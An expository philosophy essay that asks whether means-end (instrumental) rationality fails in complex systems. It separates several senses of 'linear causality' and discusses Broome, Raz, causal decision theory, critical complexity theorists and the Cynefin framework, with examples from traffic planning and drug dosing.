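# Instrumental rationality and linear causality in complex systems

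## What complex systems are and what "linear causality" can mean

Instrumental rationality is rationality in the choice of means to ends. Philosophers usually express it as the principle of instrumental rationality, which requires an agent to take the most effective available means to its end. Economists, engineers and planners routinely rely on this principle, mostly without naming it. Critics in systems theory, pragmatist philosophy and the study of complex systems object that it works only where causes are simple, orderly and "linear", and that causes in economies, ecosystems and large organisations are not.

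Suppose a city council wants to shorten journeys to work. It could widen the main road, retime the traffic lights, charge drivers who enter the centre, or run more buses. According to the principle, the council should estimate how each measure would affect journey times and choose the one that would reduce them most. A critic will reply that such estimates are of little use, because the measures act on a system of many thousands of people who respond to them. A stock example, which *A beginner's guide to crossing the road* (van der Merwe and Broadbent, 2024) also uses, is the extra lane that draws in new traffic and so saves less time than the planners had hoped. Both sides can accept this example but disagree about whether the council estimated badly or was wrong to estimate at all.

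An end is an outcome that an agent intends to bring about, in this case shorter journeys. A means is an act or state of affairs through which the agent expects to bring about the end. If the new lane fails to shorten journeys, it is still a means, but an ineffective one. A goal-directed agent is any person, organisation or machine that selects acts by their expected contribution to a goal, such as the council or a driver choosing a route.

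Feedback occurs when an effect acts back on its own cause. When car journeys become faster, more people drive, and the added traffic slows the journeys, so this loop damps the original improvement. Other loops amplify a change. When passengers stop using a bus service, the operator cuts it back, and more passengers leave.

An intervention sets a variable from outside the system, which is different from observing its value. For example, journeys are quick on public holidays, when many drivers stay at home. A council that observes few cars on the road can predict a quick journey, but it can't conclude that putting a barrier across the high street would make journeys quicker, because the barrier would only send drivers along another route.

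Van der Merwe and Broadbent also distinguish acting on a complex system from acting in one. The council acts on the traffic, whereas a pedestrian crossing the road acts in it. The pedestrian has no interest in the traffic as a whole and nearly always gets across.

### What makes a system complex

The shortest definition, from Richardson and Cilliers in *What Is Complexity Science?*, is that a complex system has "a large number of entities that display a high level of nonlinear interactivity". They called it the most useful definition they had found, but said the field had not agreed on one. They noted that the physicist Seth Lloyd had compiled at least 31 definitions of complexity.

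This definition includes the word "nonlinear", which complicates the dispute. If complex systems are nonlinear by definition, then linear causality fails in them by definition, and the council learns nothing from being told so until somebody explains which kind of linearity is missing.

*Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2019) instead lists two groups of features. Five are conditions for complexity: many elements, many interactions, disorder (some randomness in the parts or their interactions), openness to the environment (which keeps the system out of equilibrium) and feedback. The other eight are products that can arise from these conditions: nonlinearity, self-organisation (order that nobody directs), robustness of order, robustness of function, nestedness, adaptive behaviour, modularity and memory. A system is complex if it has all the conditions and at least one of the products.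 City traffic qualifies, with self-organisation as one of its products, since jams form and dissolve without anybody organising them.

Nonlinearity is only one of the eight products on this list, so a system could be complex without it. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011), in *What is a complex system?*, had already argued that some of the features scientists usually cite are neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity. Mazzocchi (2025), in *An Investigation Into the Notion of Complex Systems*, writes that nonlinearity is a highly distinctive and recurring attribute, but that some complex systems obey linear dynamics, at least in the mathematical sense.

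Wiesner and Ladyman think that no single measure can replace the list and let us rank systems by complexity, because each candidate measures one feature and misses the rest. Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution and is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A series of fair coin tosses therefore has maximum entropy, though nobody thinks of a coin as a complex system. Measures of order don't show how the order arose. The lanes in which ants walk to their food and the queues at a supermarket checkout may be equally orderly, even though nobody directs the ants. There is no measure of feedback as such, so researchers build a model with feedback in it and check whether it reproduces what they observed.

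The list is also more useful in practice. A council that learns that its traffic adapts, or has strong feedback, knows at least where to distrust its forecast, but it wouldn't know what to do differently if it learned only that the traffic scores high on an index of complexity.

Estrada (2023), in *What is a Complex System, After All?*, objects that a definition shouldn't be a list of accompanying features. He proposes that a system is complex when the identity of the whole depends on the parts and the identity of the parts depends on the whole. Mazzocchi doubts that complex systems share a single essence. On his view, a heated fluid that forms convection cells and a living organism are both complex, but they are different types with overlapping features. Physicists may yet settle on something like Estrada's definition, but the list is more useful for deciding how to act, because its features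 cause different kinds of problems for an agent. A working definition can draw on both the short formula and the list: a complex system has many parts whose interactions, with feedback and adaptation, produce behaviour that is hard to infer from the individual parts.

A system can have many parts without being complex. Amaral and Ottino (2004), in *Complex networks*, give the example of the Boeing 747-400, which has about three million parts, excluding fasteners. Each part has a fixed role and follows rules that engineers understand. One defect in a critical part can stop the whole machine, so designers include spare copies. Amaral and Ottino call such a system complicated. A stock market, unlike a jet engine, is complex because traders come and go, watch one another and change their rules when prices move. Amaral and Ottino prefer to contrast the aircraft with a flock of migrating geese,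 which has far fewer members than the aircraft has parts. When the lead bird drops back, another replaces it and the flock flies on.

Intricate behaviour isn't enough either. A pendulum that hangs from another pendulum is a simple system with well-known equations, and it moves chaotically.

The line between complicated and complex systems is less sharp than the examples of the engine and the market suggest. Estrada found one publication that calls the modern aeroplane one of the clearest examples of a complex system and another that denies that a Boeing jet is complex at all. Alderson and Doyle (2010) hold that advanced technology is now approaching biology in complexity, with a similar architecture of layers, protocols and feedback control. Some of this disagreement probably comes from drawing the boundary of the system in different places. Amaral and Ottino themselves remark that a Boeing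 without its crew can adjust little to anything extraordinary. If the boundary includes the crew, the airline and air traffic control, the system adapts quite well. Similarly, a highway considered as asphalt and signals is complicated at most, but Ottino, in *Engineering complex systems*, names highways as complex systems, which makes sense if the drivers belong to them.

Kurtz and Snowden observe in *The new dynamics of strategy* that people can also make a system predictable by imposing order on their interactions and maintaining it. For example, a pedestrian signal makes it predictable when drivers will stop and pedestrians will walk at a crossing.

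### Four properties under one name

"Linear causality" belongs to an older picture of science, which Geyer and Rihani, in *The Death of Order and Dawn of Complexity*, call the Newtonian or linear paradigm. On this picture, as *Complexity and Philosophy* by Heylighen, Cilliers and Gershenson describes it, once we take a thing apart and find the laws that govern its components, the future of the whole follows with certainty. The picture combines several assumptions, and writers on complexity use "nonlinear" when one or another of them fails. Mazzocchi means that outputs are not proportional to inputs. Van der Merwe and Broadbent call interactions nonlinear when their causes and effects are unpredictable. Wiesner and Ladyman report that social scientists mostly mean causal links that form something more complicated than a single chain. A lexicon entry from the Exploratorium, a science museum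 in San Francisco, ties linearity both to proportion and to the idea that one can understand a system from its parts. It is better to name these four assumptions separately: proportionality, predictability, a single causal chain, and the possibility of understanding a system from its parts.

*Proportionality* means that a change in a cause changes the effect by a fixed multiple, and that the combined effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects. In symbols, y = ax + bz, where x and z are causes, y is the effect, and a and b are fixed numbers. Traffic doesn't behave like this, because an extra car that delays nobody at five in the morning delays everyone behind it at half past eight.

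Disproportionate effects need not be mysterious, though. Wiesner and Ladyman cite the finding that mammals' metabolic rate is proportional to their body mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal with twice the mass needs about 1.7 times the energy. This relation holds across species and does not describe an intervention on a single animal. Mazzocchi's heated fluid is a more dramatic case. As the temperature difference between the bottom and the top grows, the fluid at first only conducts heat, but at a critical value small fluctuations grow into a circulating current.

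*One-way order* means that causes lead to effects in a chain and the effects do not act back on their causes: A → B → C, with no arrow from C to A. Rain wets the road and the wet road lengthens braking distances, but long braking distances don't bring rain. The new lane breaks this order, since journey speed affects the number of cars and the number of cars affects journey speed. Each cause in this loop still comes before its effect, as when Monday's quick journeys bring out extra drivers on Tuesday. The loop exists between speed and the number of cars as general quantities, and if we date each of their values, it becomes a long chain again.

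*Separability* means that each cause makes its own contribution, which one can change without altering how the other causes work. It can be written as y = f(x) + g(z), and it fails when the equation needs a term containing both x and z. Heylighen et al. give the example of a car, whose weight is the sum of its components' weights but whose top speed is not a sum of separate contributions, because what a stronger engine adds depends on the gears and the body. In the city, a second lane may add nothing if the lights at its end let through only as many cars per minute as before.

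*Repeatability*, finally, means that the same act in the same kind of situation has the same kind of effect, so past cases guide future ones. Formally, y = f(x) with the same f on every occasion. A council relies on repeatability when it copies another city's road charge. Repeatability is also a large part of what Kurtz and Snowden call the "assumption of order", under which the causal links in past behaviour yield best practice for the future. Means-end reasoning seems to depend on repeatability more than on the other three. An agent can plot a curve, model a loop or test a combination, but it has to learn each of these from earlier cases. If earlier cases are no guide at all, it has no basis for an expectation.

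### How the properties come apart

Real systems often lack several of these properties at once, which may be why one word came to cover them all. Wiesner and Ladyman illustrate feedback with the Lotka-Volterra model of prey x and predators y, say rabbits and foxes:

dx/dt = Ax − Bxy
dy/dt = −Cy + Dxy

A and C determine how fast each species would grow or decline alone, and B and D govern predation. Each population appears in the equation for the other, so one-way order fails. Separability also fails because predation depends on the product xy, so the effect of one more fox on the rabbits depends on how many rabbits there are. Proportionality fails because doubling both populations quadruples the predation term. Repeatability still holds, because the model runs through the same cycle every time it starts from the same numbers.

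Simpler cases remove one property and leave the others mostly in place. A thermostat has feedback by design. The usual household kind, which only switches the boiler on and off, has a threshold and so isn't proportional, but take one that opens a valve in proportion to the gap between the set temperature S and the room temperature T. With outdoor temperature O, the room obeys

dT/dt = c(O − T) + k(S − T)

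and settles at T = (cO + kS)/(c + k). Let k be four times c. With 0 degrees outside and the dial at 20, the room settles at 16. Turn the dial up by 5 degrees and the room gains 4; turn it up by 10 and the room gains 8. If the weather warms by 5 degrees the room gains 1, and if that happens together with the 5 degrees on the dial it gains 5, exactly the sum. The equation is linear in the strict mathematical sense, and the system is a loop.

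So feedback alone is no argument against pursuing ends and, if anything, it supports doing so. Heylighen and his co-authors explain that cybernetics, the study of control and communication, accounts for goal-directed action through feedback loops in which a system suppresses deviations from a preferred state.

The rule x → 4x(1 − x) is a special case of the logistic map, which biologists use as a simple model of how one population changes from generation to generation. Here x is the population as a fraction of its possible maximum. A value of 0.1 leads to 0.36, and 0.2 leads to 0.64, which is less than double. A value of 0.5 leads to 1, but 0.8 leads to 0.64 again, because above the midpoint a larger population now means a smaller one next time. The output is not proportional to the input, even though there is only one variable, with no other cause to interact with, and the rule never changes.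 Some authors count repeated application of the rule as feedback, since each output becomes the next input, but a single step contains no loop. Repeated many times, the rule produces chaos, but Wiesner and Ladyman insist that chaos and complexity are distinct, and one equation in one variable is far simpler than a stock market.

Separability fails when drugs interact. Suppose two drugs each lower blood pressure by 10 points alone and by 35 points together, in every patient on every day. With doses x and z, the fall in pressure might be 10x + 10z + 15xz. A doctor can't work out the joint effect by adding the separate effects, but she can look it up and rely on it because the interaction is perfectly repeatable.

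This case also shows that the four properties are not wholly independent. For any fixed dose of the second drug, the effect of the first still grows in a straight line, so one half of proportionality holds. The other half, that joint effects are sums, fails, and so does separability. Strict proportionality therefore implies separability, but the converse is false. If the fall were 10x² + 10z², each drug would contribute separately, but neither contribution would be proportional to the dose.

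Repeatability can fail on its own, as with a spring balance that has hung in a damp shed for years. On any given day, each extra kilogram stretches the spring by the same length, but rust changes that length every month in a way the owner can't predict. The relation is proportional, separable and one-way whenever he uses the balance. Last month's readings are still no guide to this month's, so he would do well to check the balance against a known weight first.

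In a fifth use, "linear" describes a way of deliberating. A planner proceeds linearly if she first fixes her ends, then chooses the means and then carries them out, without going back. This describes what the planner does, whatever the causes in the world are like. Kurtz and Snowden tell of some West Point graduates who had to manage the playtime of a kindergarten. They identified objectives, prepared backup plans, tried to order the children's play accordingly, and got chaos. They then watched experienced teachers, who allow some freedom at the start, then step in to stabilise the patterns they want and disrupt those they don't. This is only an anecdote, but it describes a difference in procedure, since both groups had the same sort of class to manage. The teachers also had ends, and they chose their interventions for the effects they expected. A linear procedure can also work when the causes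 are not linear. Dough does not rise in proportion to the yeast added, but a baker who decides on a loaf, chooses a recipe and follows it through will succeed on most mornings.

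## What the principle of instrumental rationality requires

The West Point graduates and the experienced teachers both wanted an orderly playtime, but only the teachers got one. Whether the graduates were irrational depends on what the principle of instrumental rationality requires, and philosophers use that name for at least three requirements. The weakest, the coherence version, forbids an agent to intend an end without also intending what she believes is necessary for it. The effectiveness version is stronger and requires her to take the best available means. The expected utility version, which economists and decision theorists use, requires her to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. These versions rest on very different assumptions about causes, so an objection that refutes one may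 not affect another.

### Coherence

Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of the principle in 1785. He wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason governs his actions. The principle applies whatever the end is. In Kant's examples, a doctor wants to cure a patient and a poisoner wants to kill a victim, and either man is irrational if he won't intend what he believes he has to do. Later readers corrected Kant's statement by adding the condition about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out that it is not incoherent to fail to will a necessary means that one has never heard of.

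David Hume, often cited as the father of the principle, may not have accepted it. He held that reason only discovers truth and falsehood, so a choice of means can be faulted only when it rests on a false belief, and even then the fault is strictly in the belief. Two cases count against this view. In one, which the Encyclopedia takes from the philosopher John Broome, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs but is plainly irrational. In the other, a driver heading for Memphis stays on the wrong highway because he falsely believes it is the only way there, but his intentions are consistent with each other.

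The most careful wording comes from Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*. Slightly simplified, rationality requires the following to hold of any person N at any time:

The principle of instrumental rationality requires that if a person intends an end, believes the end will come about only if a certain means does, and believes that means will come about only if she intends it, then she intends the means.

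An example from Broome shows why the last of the three conditions is needed. The Queen intends to catch a plane at ten and believes that she will catch it only if she is awake at six. She will be up at five anyway to feed the corgis, so she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six.

Broome reads the requirement as having wide scope, meaning that it governs the combination of attitudes rather than the intention to take the means alone. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he must kill his rival to do so. On a narrow-scope reading, rationality requires him to intend the killing because he has that end and that belief. On the wide-scope reading, he can also satisfy the requirement by dropping either the intention to stay in power or the belief. Adopting an end that calls for murder doesn't by itself create a reason to murder. Necessity has a similar logic.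 It is necessarily true that if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. But if Tom is in fact a bachelor, it doesn't follow that he is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married last year.

The failure of linear causality is no objection to the coherence version of the principle, because that version presupposes nothing about causes. It concerns only what the agent believes about them, so the driver on the wrong highway satisfies it. For the same reason, it offers little guidance. The city council that wants shorter journeys has four measures to choose from, none of them necessary, so it can reject any one without incoherence as long as it intends another. If a complexity theorist persuades the council that no measure within its power will shorten journeys, the council can fully satisfy the coherence version by giving up that end.

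### Is there a distinct norm at all?

Philosophers disagree about where the requirement gets its authority. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, complains that most of them consider it uncontroversial and have said nothing about its foundation. On her account, willing an end, unlike merely wishing for it, means committing oneself to bringing it about, so an agent who neglects the means violates a law she has given herself. She also holds that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless there are norms for adopting those ends. A common objection is that people sometimes pursue ends in which they see no good. Someone who can't stop himself from planning a petty revenge hasn't prescribed it to himself in any serious sense, but he can still pursue it competently or incompetently.

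Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, goes further and denies that there is any distinct instrumental norm. He thinks philosophers have conflated two unrelated things. One is what he calls facilitative reasons. If we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have reason to follow one of the plans that would make it possible. These reasons come from the value of the thing to be done and don't depend on the agent's ends. In Raz's example, Annabel cares only about her career, but she has reason to buy food for her two-year-old whether or not feeding the child is one of her ends.

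The other kind of irrationality is neglecting one's own ends, as when a woman has resolved to buy a car, knows she must make an offer to get it, and never intends to make one. Raz places the fault in how she functions, not in the result, which may be fortunate if the car is a bad one. Weakness of will and chronic dithering can cause this neglect, but they also keep people from adopting ends they know they should adopt. He therefore concludes that the same standards of deliberation apply to ends and means, and that none of these standards is specifically instrumental.

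This last step is doubtful. A tired bookkeeper may misspell a name and add up a column wrongly from the same inattention, but that doesn't show that spelling and addition have the same rules. If the car buyer is right that she needs to make an offer, her refusal to intend one guarantees that her intention to buy will fail. Someone who merely dithers over which ends to adopt doesn't have this defect in their attitudes.

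Raz also argues against the wide-scope reading. If rationality gave us a reason either to drop the end or to take the means, then taking the means would be one way of conforming to that reason, so we would have a reason to take them, however worthless the end. Broome replies with an example. You have reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do that by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. You therefore have reason to do one or the other, but no reason at all to kill yourself. The reply seems right, though it doesn't show that we always have reason to be coherent. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, found no satisfactory argument that we do.

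Sylvan writes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that most philosophers now regard Raz's worries as special cases of a general puzzle about why coherence matters, although Sylvan thinks instrumental rationality has problems of its own. This matters less for complex systems than one might expect, because facilitative reasons depend on causes even more directly than coherence does. Raz has reason to buy a ticket to visit his grandmother on Easter Island only if she is there and the planes are flying. Even someone who fully agreed with Raz would have to find out which plans have a reasonable chance of working.

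### Taking the best means

Broome mentions in passing a further requirement, that someone who intends an end must also intend the means she thinks best for it. This is the effectiveness version, and what it requires depends almost entirely on what "best" means.

The best means to an end can't just be the one most likely to produce it, since suicide would prevent hunger more reliably than lunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of somebody who ought to take a job in Alaska. He could fly there, but the flight costs more than he would earn, and a merchant ship will take him for nothing. A means can even undermine the end it serves. Kenny wants to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. He could bake a giant loaf, but that would use up the flour for the cake. So an agent has to judge each means by everything it would bring about, including side effects on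 her other ends. The sociologist Max Weber built this into his concept of purposive rationality (*Zweckrationalität*), in which a person weighs the means against the end, the end against the side effects, and different possible ends against one another. Weber was describing a type of action rather than laying down a requirement, and he contrasted it with acting from habit, from emotion or on principle.

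Whether a means is best also depends on how likely it is to achieve the end. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he can't review it without accepting the commission. But he knows that if he accepts, he will very probably never write any of the review. Accepting therefore looks like a bad idea, even though it is necessary for the end. It is a good idea for Professor Dispatch, who is in the same situation but finishes things.

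The effectiveness version presupposes that the agent's acts make a difference to whether the end comes about, and that she has some idea what difference. The exception is an act that serves an end by being part of it, as playing one bar is part of playing the sonata. Sylvan's example is knocking before entering a room, which is what respecting the occupant's privacy amounts to on that occasion, not a cause of it. Sylvan would rather not call this instrumental reasoning. Whatever we call it, doubts about causes don't affect it, but they do affect the council's case, because retiming the lights is not part of a shorter journey.

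### Expected utility

Decision theory turns these considerations into a formula. For an act a with possible outcomes o,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the act, V(o) is the value of the outcome to the agent, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The principle requires the agent to choose the act with the highest total. The values account for side effects and competing ends, and the probabilities account for chance.

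Suppose a doctor can give a patient 0, 10 or 20 units of a drug, and the chances of recovery are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. If recovery is worth 1 and everything else 0, each dose's score equals its chance of recovery, so she should give 10 units. The effect is far from proportional to the dose, since the first ten units raise the chance of recovery by 0.5 and the next ten lower it by 0.4. This is no problem for the principle, because the formula scores each act separately, without any assumption about how the scores relate to one another.

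Assuming proportionality could mislead the doctor earlier, when she estimates the chances. If she had evidence only about doses of 0 and 20 and drew a straight line between them, she would expect a chance of 0.35 at a dose of 10. She would then give 20 and halve her patient's prospects. Her mistake would be about the drug, since the formula would have given the right answer if her estimates had been roughly right. Each of the three chances could be off by anything less than 0.2 in either direction, and 10 would still have the highest estimated chance.

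The principle does not require effects to be separable, just as it does not require them to be proportional. The two blood-pressure drugs lower pressure by 10 points each alone and by 35 together, so the doctor has four options to score: neither drug, the first, the second, or both. Feedback in itself does not matter either. Somebody who turns up a thermostat by 5 degrees needs to know that the room will end up 4 degrees warmer, and that figure already includes the effect of the feedback.

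The doctor does need the drug's effects to be repeatable. Her 0.8 presumably comes from earlier patients. If the drug changed from batch to batch as unpredictably as the rusty spring balance, she couldn't use that figure to predict anything about the patient in front of her. Without any estimate she couldn't rank the doses, so she would have no answer rather than a wrong one.

### Doing and observing

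The phrase "probability given the act" has two meanings, and the difference matters a great deal in practice. In medicine, for example, it can mean the probability of recovery given that a patient is observed to have had a certain dose, or the probability of recovery given that the doctor administers that dose.

Suppose half of all patients are robust and half are frail, and that frail patients tolerate large doses badly. Doctors know this, so they have mostly given 20 units to robust patients and 10 to frail ones. In the hospital's records, 95 per cent of those who had 20 units were robust, 95 per cent of those who had 10 were frail, and the untreated patients were an even mixture.

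| Dose | Recovery, robust patients | Recovery, frail patients | Recovery if everyone gets this dose | Recovery in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.665 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.715 |

A dose of 10 is better than a dose of 20 for robust patients, and far better for frail ones. But in the records, the patients on 20 did better, because nearly all of them were robust to begin with. A doctor who put the recorded frequencies into the formula would choose 20.

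Let k stand for the patient's constitution. The recorded frequency is

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | a, k) × P(k | a)

which weights each type of patient by how common it was among those who got the dose. For a dose of 20 that makes 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.715. What the doctor needs is

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | a, k) × P(k)

which weights each type by how common it is among patients in general: 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.4. The only difference is that P(k) has replaced P(k | a), because giving somebody a large dose doesn't make her robust. The calculation works only if k covers every common cause of dose and recovery, and includes nothing that the dose itself affects.

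The "do" in the formula is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, which cuts a variable off from its usual causes. One of Pearl's examples is a sprinkler that normally runs according to the season. If you see it running, you can infer that it is probably the dry season, but you can't infer this if you turned it on yourself, though the pavement will get just as wet. The barrier across the high street in the council's city was also an intervention of this kind.

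Causal decision theorists, such as Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis, hold that a rational agent should use probabilities of this second kind. In Pearl's notation their formula is

U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × V(o)

Their opponents, the evidential decision theorists, keep the plain conditional probability. They can reply that a doctor making a choice knows more than the hospital's records contain. If she has examined the patient, she can condition on the patient's constitution, and then both formulas rank 10 highest. The two schools disagree in stranger cases, where an act is evidence of something the agent can neither observe nor affect. For a council or a doctor working from statistics, the causal formula is safer.

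Papineau (2025) argues in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* that a rational choice has to rest on the difference the act makes to the chance of the outcome, averaged over the circumstances the agent doesn't know about. She need not know whether the act would be decisive in her own case. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer and smoking were harmless, smoking would still be an excellent predictor of cancer, but quitting wouldn't lower anyone's risk. Papineau adds that it makes no practical difference whether the world is deterministic, since an agent with limited information has to act on averages either way. He also finds that correlations can reveal that one quantity causes another without any assumption about the shape of the law that connects them. So neither choosing an act nor discovering causes requires the deterministic, linear universe that critics of means-end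 reasoning often attack.

### Standards, procedures and evidence

The expected utility formula can serve as a standard for ranking choices or as a procedure for making them, and one can accept it as a standard while rejecting it as a procedure. Calculating is often the wrong choice by that standard, because it takes time and effort, which have consequences too. A doctor who looks up "10 units" on a printed card and gives 10 units has chosen the act with the highest expected utility without calculating anything. If another doctor lists every possible outcome and assigns a probability to each, the patient might die before she finishes. Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality concerns how agents with such limits on their time and knowledge can choose well.

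If we say that the teachers' procedure was better than the West Point graduates' because it worked better, we are judging both by the effectiveness standard. This reasoning fits Raz's account less well, since he locates instrumental irrationality in how the agent thinks and not in the results. But even he values the capacity for instrumental rationality largely because it makes people more effective. A critic can still object that a standard is useless if no procedure gets anyone closer to meeting it. Whether this is ever true in complex systems is an empirical question, and the example of the printed card shows that an agent can sometimes comply with the formula without applying it.

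The other distinction is whether a choice is best relative to the agent's beliefs, the agent's evidence or the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes somebody who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol, believing the petrol is gin. His choice is good relative to his beliefs but terrible relative to the facts. It is also good relative to his evidence if the bottle came from a shop with a gin label on it, but not if it was standing in the garage and smelled of petrol. In *Instrumental Rationality*, a reply to Raz, Sobel defends a notion of the right answer that ignores the agent's limited knowledge, on the ground that there is something our deliberation can miss. We need such a notion to say what the drinker got wrong, but it is a poor basis for blaming him.

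The option that is best on the evidence can even be one that the agent knows isn't best in fact. In an example of Frank Jackson's, a doctor has three drugs for a skin complaint. The first will relieve it but not cure it. Of the other two, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the first drug, even though she knows for certain that it isn't the best of the three.

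The council's extra lane can fail in either way. If the planners ignored well-known studies of how new roads attract new traffic, they chose badly given their evidence. If the lane failed because a large employer unexpectedly moved its offices to the far end of the road, they may have chosen as well as anyone could. Journeys are equally slow in both cases, so the result alone can't show whether the council was irrational.

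## The argument that means-end reasoning fails in complex systems

Some critics think the council went wrong before it compared any measures, by assuming it could trace a path from its decision to the result. Minka Woermann, a philosopher in the South African school called critical complexity, makes this charge against what she calls "modernist" rationality. Van der Merwe (2022), in *Rational Decision-Making in a Complex World*, quotes her description of it, in which people decide by reasonable principles and calculations and see the path from decision to outcome "in terms of a linear causality". Woermann objects that real decisions require judgement beyond calculation, because they depend on a context and no description of a context is ever final.

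Her school takes this last idea from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. He held that a word gets its meaning from its differences from other words, and that these differences shift with every use, so no meaning ever settles completely. As a mild example, engineers may define "congestion" by counting cars per minute while residents think of noise and fumes, and the forecast will depend on whose meaning the council adopts.

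Paul Cilliers, who founded the school, applied the same thought to models. No model simpler than a complex system can capture all of it, so the modeller has to choose what to leave out. For this reason, Cilliers held that ignoring the complexity of a situation is an ethical error as well as a technical one (van der Merwe, 2024, *How Darwin can help Post-Structuralists Maintain that Apartheid was Unconditionally Unjust*). The incompleteness of models doesn't prove much by itself. A street map leaves out nearly everything about a city, but a visitor can still use it to find the station. Omissions become dangerous when small factors can have large effects, because a factor the modeller ignored as minor may not stay minor. Cilliers's point therefore threatens means-end reasoning only when effects can be out of proportion to their causes.

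Cilliers also favoured neural networks, models in which simple units pass signals along connections of different strengths. Training starts from random strengths and adjusts them over many examples until the right inputs reliably produce the right outputs. Van der Merwe (2021), in *On Paul Cilliers' approach to complexity*, argues that nobody can consistently prefer one kind of model and also hold that all models are provisional and tied to a context. Perhaps one can, if the preference is provisional too. Cilliers was also relying on repeatability when he recommended neural networks. They can learn effects that are neither proportional nor separable, but they are of no use unless new cases resemble the examples they learned from.

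Edgar Morin, a French thinker who influenced the school, uses the phrase "ecology of action" for the way an action's results come to differ from what the person intended. Other people respond, events intervene, and the result may even defeat the original purpose, as when the extra lane fills with new traffic. Morin rejects the fixed plan but not means-end reasoning itself. In a passage that van der Merwe and Broadbent quote, he calls action "strategy", meaning that an agent starts with several scenarios and changes them as new information arrives and accidents happen. He also holds that free action depends on knowing and using "constants, structures, laws", and he still expects an agent to estimate her chances of success.

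In *Dynamics in Action*, Alicia Juarrero (2000) argues that philosophers of action rely on a flawed idea of cause borrowed from Newton's mechanics. They treat an intention as a single push from outside that sets off behaviour, as a cue sets a billiard ball moving. But an intention goes on guiding an act until the act is complete, as when someone carries a full cup across a room. On her account, the intention works as a constraint that continually changes which movements are likely. She finds the same pattern in other complex systems, whose parts form a whole that then limits what the parts can do. In a beehive, for example, the workers lose the ability to reproduce, but the hive can do far more than any single bee.

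The philosopher Mario Bunge had objected to claims of this sort on the grounds that a level of organisation is only a set, and therefore a concept, and that concepts can't act on anything. Juarrero replies that wholes do constrain their parts and that Bunge would be right only if every cause had to push. Someone choosing means doesn't need to settle this dispute. The doctor who gives 10 units of a drug needs to know how the patient's chances would differ with another dose, and that difference is the same whether the drug works by collisions or by constraints. Juarrero's argument is also mainly about how intentions produce behaviour, and only indirectly about whether the behaviour will have the intended result.

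Her remarks on history pose a greater threat to means-end reasoning. Complex systems, she writes, retain the effects of their past, and at certain points a small, unrepeatable fluctuation determines how they reorganise. We can explain such changes only afterwards, by telling the story in detail. Her example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Nobody could have predicted that Nora would leave her family, but by the end of the play the audience understands why she does.

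### Horkheimer's different complaint

The complexity critics say that instrumental reason doesn't work in complex systems. Max Horkheimer and other critical theorists of the Frankfurt School had a different complaint, that people can use it to find means to any end but not to judge whether the end is worth pursuing. This complaint becomes more serious the better instrumental reason works, since a government with vile ends does more harm if it is efficient. John Dewey and Niklas Luhmann raise another problem, that ends change while people pursue them.

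In *Defending Instrumental Rationality against Critical Theorists*, Blau (2021) answers the Frankfurt School by pointing out that people almost always have several ends, so one end can rule out immoral means to another. This does not answer Woermann, because someone with several ends needs to know even more about the effects of her acts.

Some writers make both complaints at once. In *The Problem of Complexity*, Preiser (2012) warns that if we slip into "linear, instrumental" thinking, we will come to resemble our own oversimplified models and be "machine-like, self-centred, heartless". But oversimplifying the world and being heartless are different faults that need different remedies; a better traffic model, for example, would not make a heartless council kinder.

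### The Cynefin framework

Kurtz and Snowden, who write about strategy in organisations, make the more limited claim that three assumptions behind most organisational decision-making hold in some contexts but not in all. The assumption of order is that causes and effects have stable links which people can discover and use. The assumption of rational choice is that people decide only by minimising pain or maximising pleasure, so managers can steer them with rewards and penalties. The assumption of intentional capability is that anyone who acquires a capability means to use it, which they say leads us to treat accidental actions as deliberate.

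Only the assumption of order bears directly on the principle of instrumental rationality. The other two are about predicting other people, and an agent can drop both and still choose means to its ends. For example, a general who realises that his rival may have bought tanks only for parades can still plan, with one more possibility to consider.

Kurtz and Snowden's Cynefin framework sorts situations by their causes and recommends a way of acting in each.

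| Domain | Causes and effects | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Repeatable, generally linear and beyond dispute | Sense, categorise, respond |
| Knowable | Stable, but spread out over time and space and perhaps clear only to experts | Sense, analyse, respond |
| Complex | Coherent only in retrospect; they do not repeat | Probe, sense, respond |
| Chaos | No relations that anyone can perceive | Act, sense, respond |

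A fifth domain, disorder, lies in the middle and covers situations that people interpret in conflicting ways.

In the complex domain, a pattern looks logical once it has formed, but many others could have formed and would have looked just as logical. A manager should therefore probe the situation to make patterns visible, then strengthen the ones she wants and disrupt the others. The experienced kindergarten teachers did this. The cleverest teachers also "seed the space" to make the patterns they want more likely to emerge, presumably by doing things like putting out the right toys, which is still choosing a means to an end.

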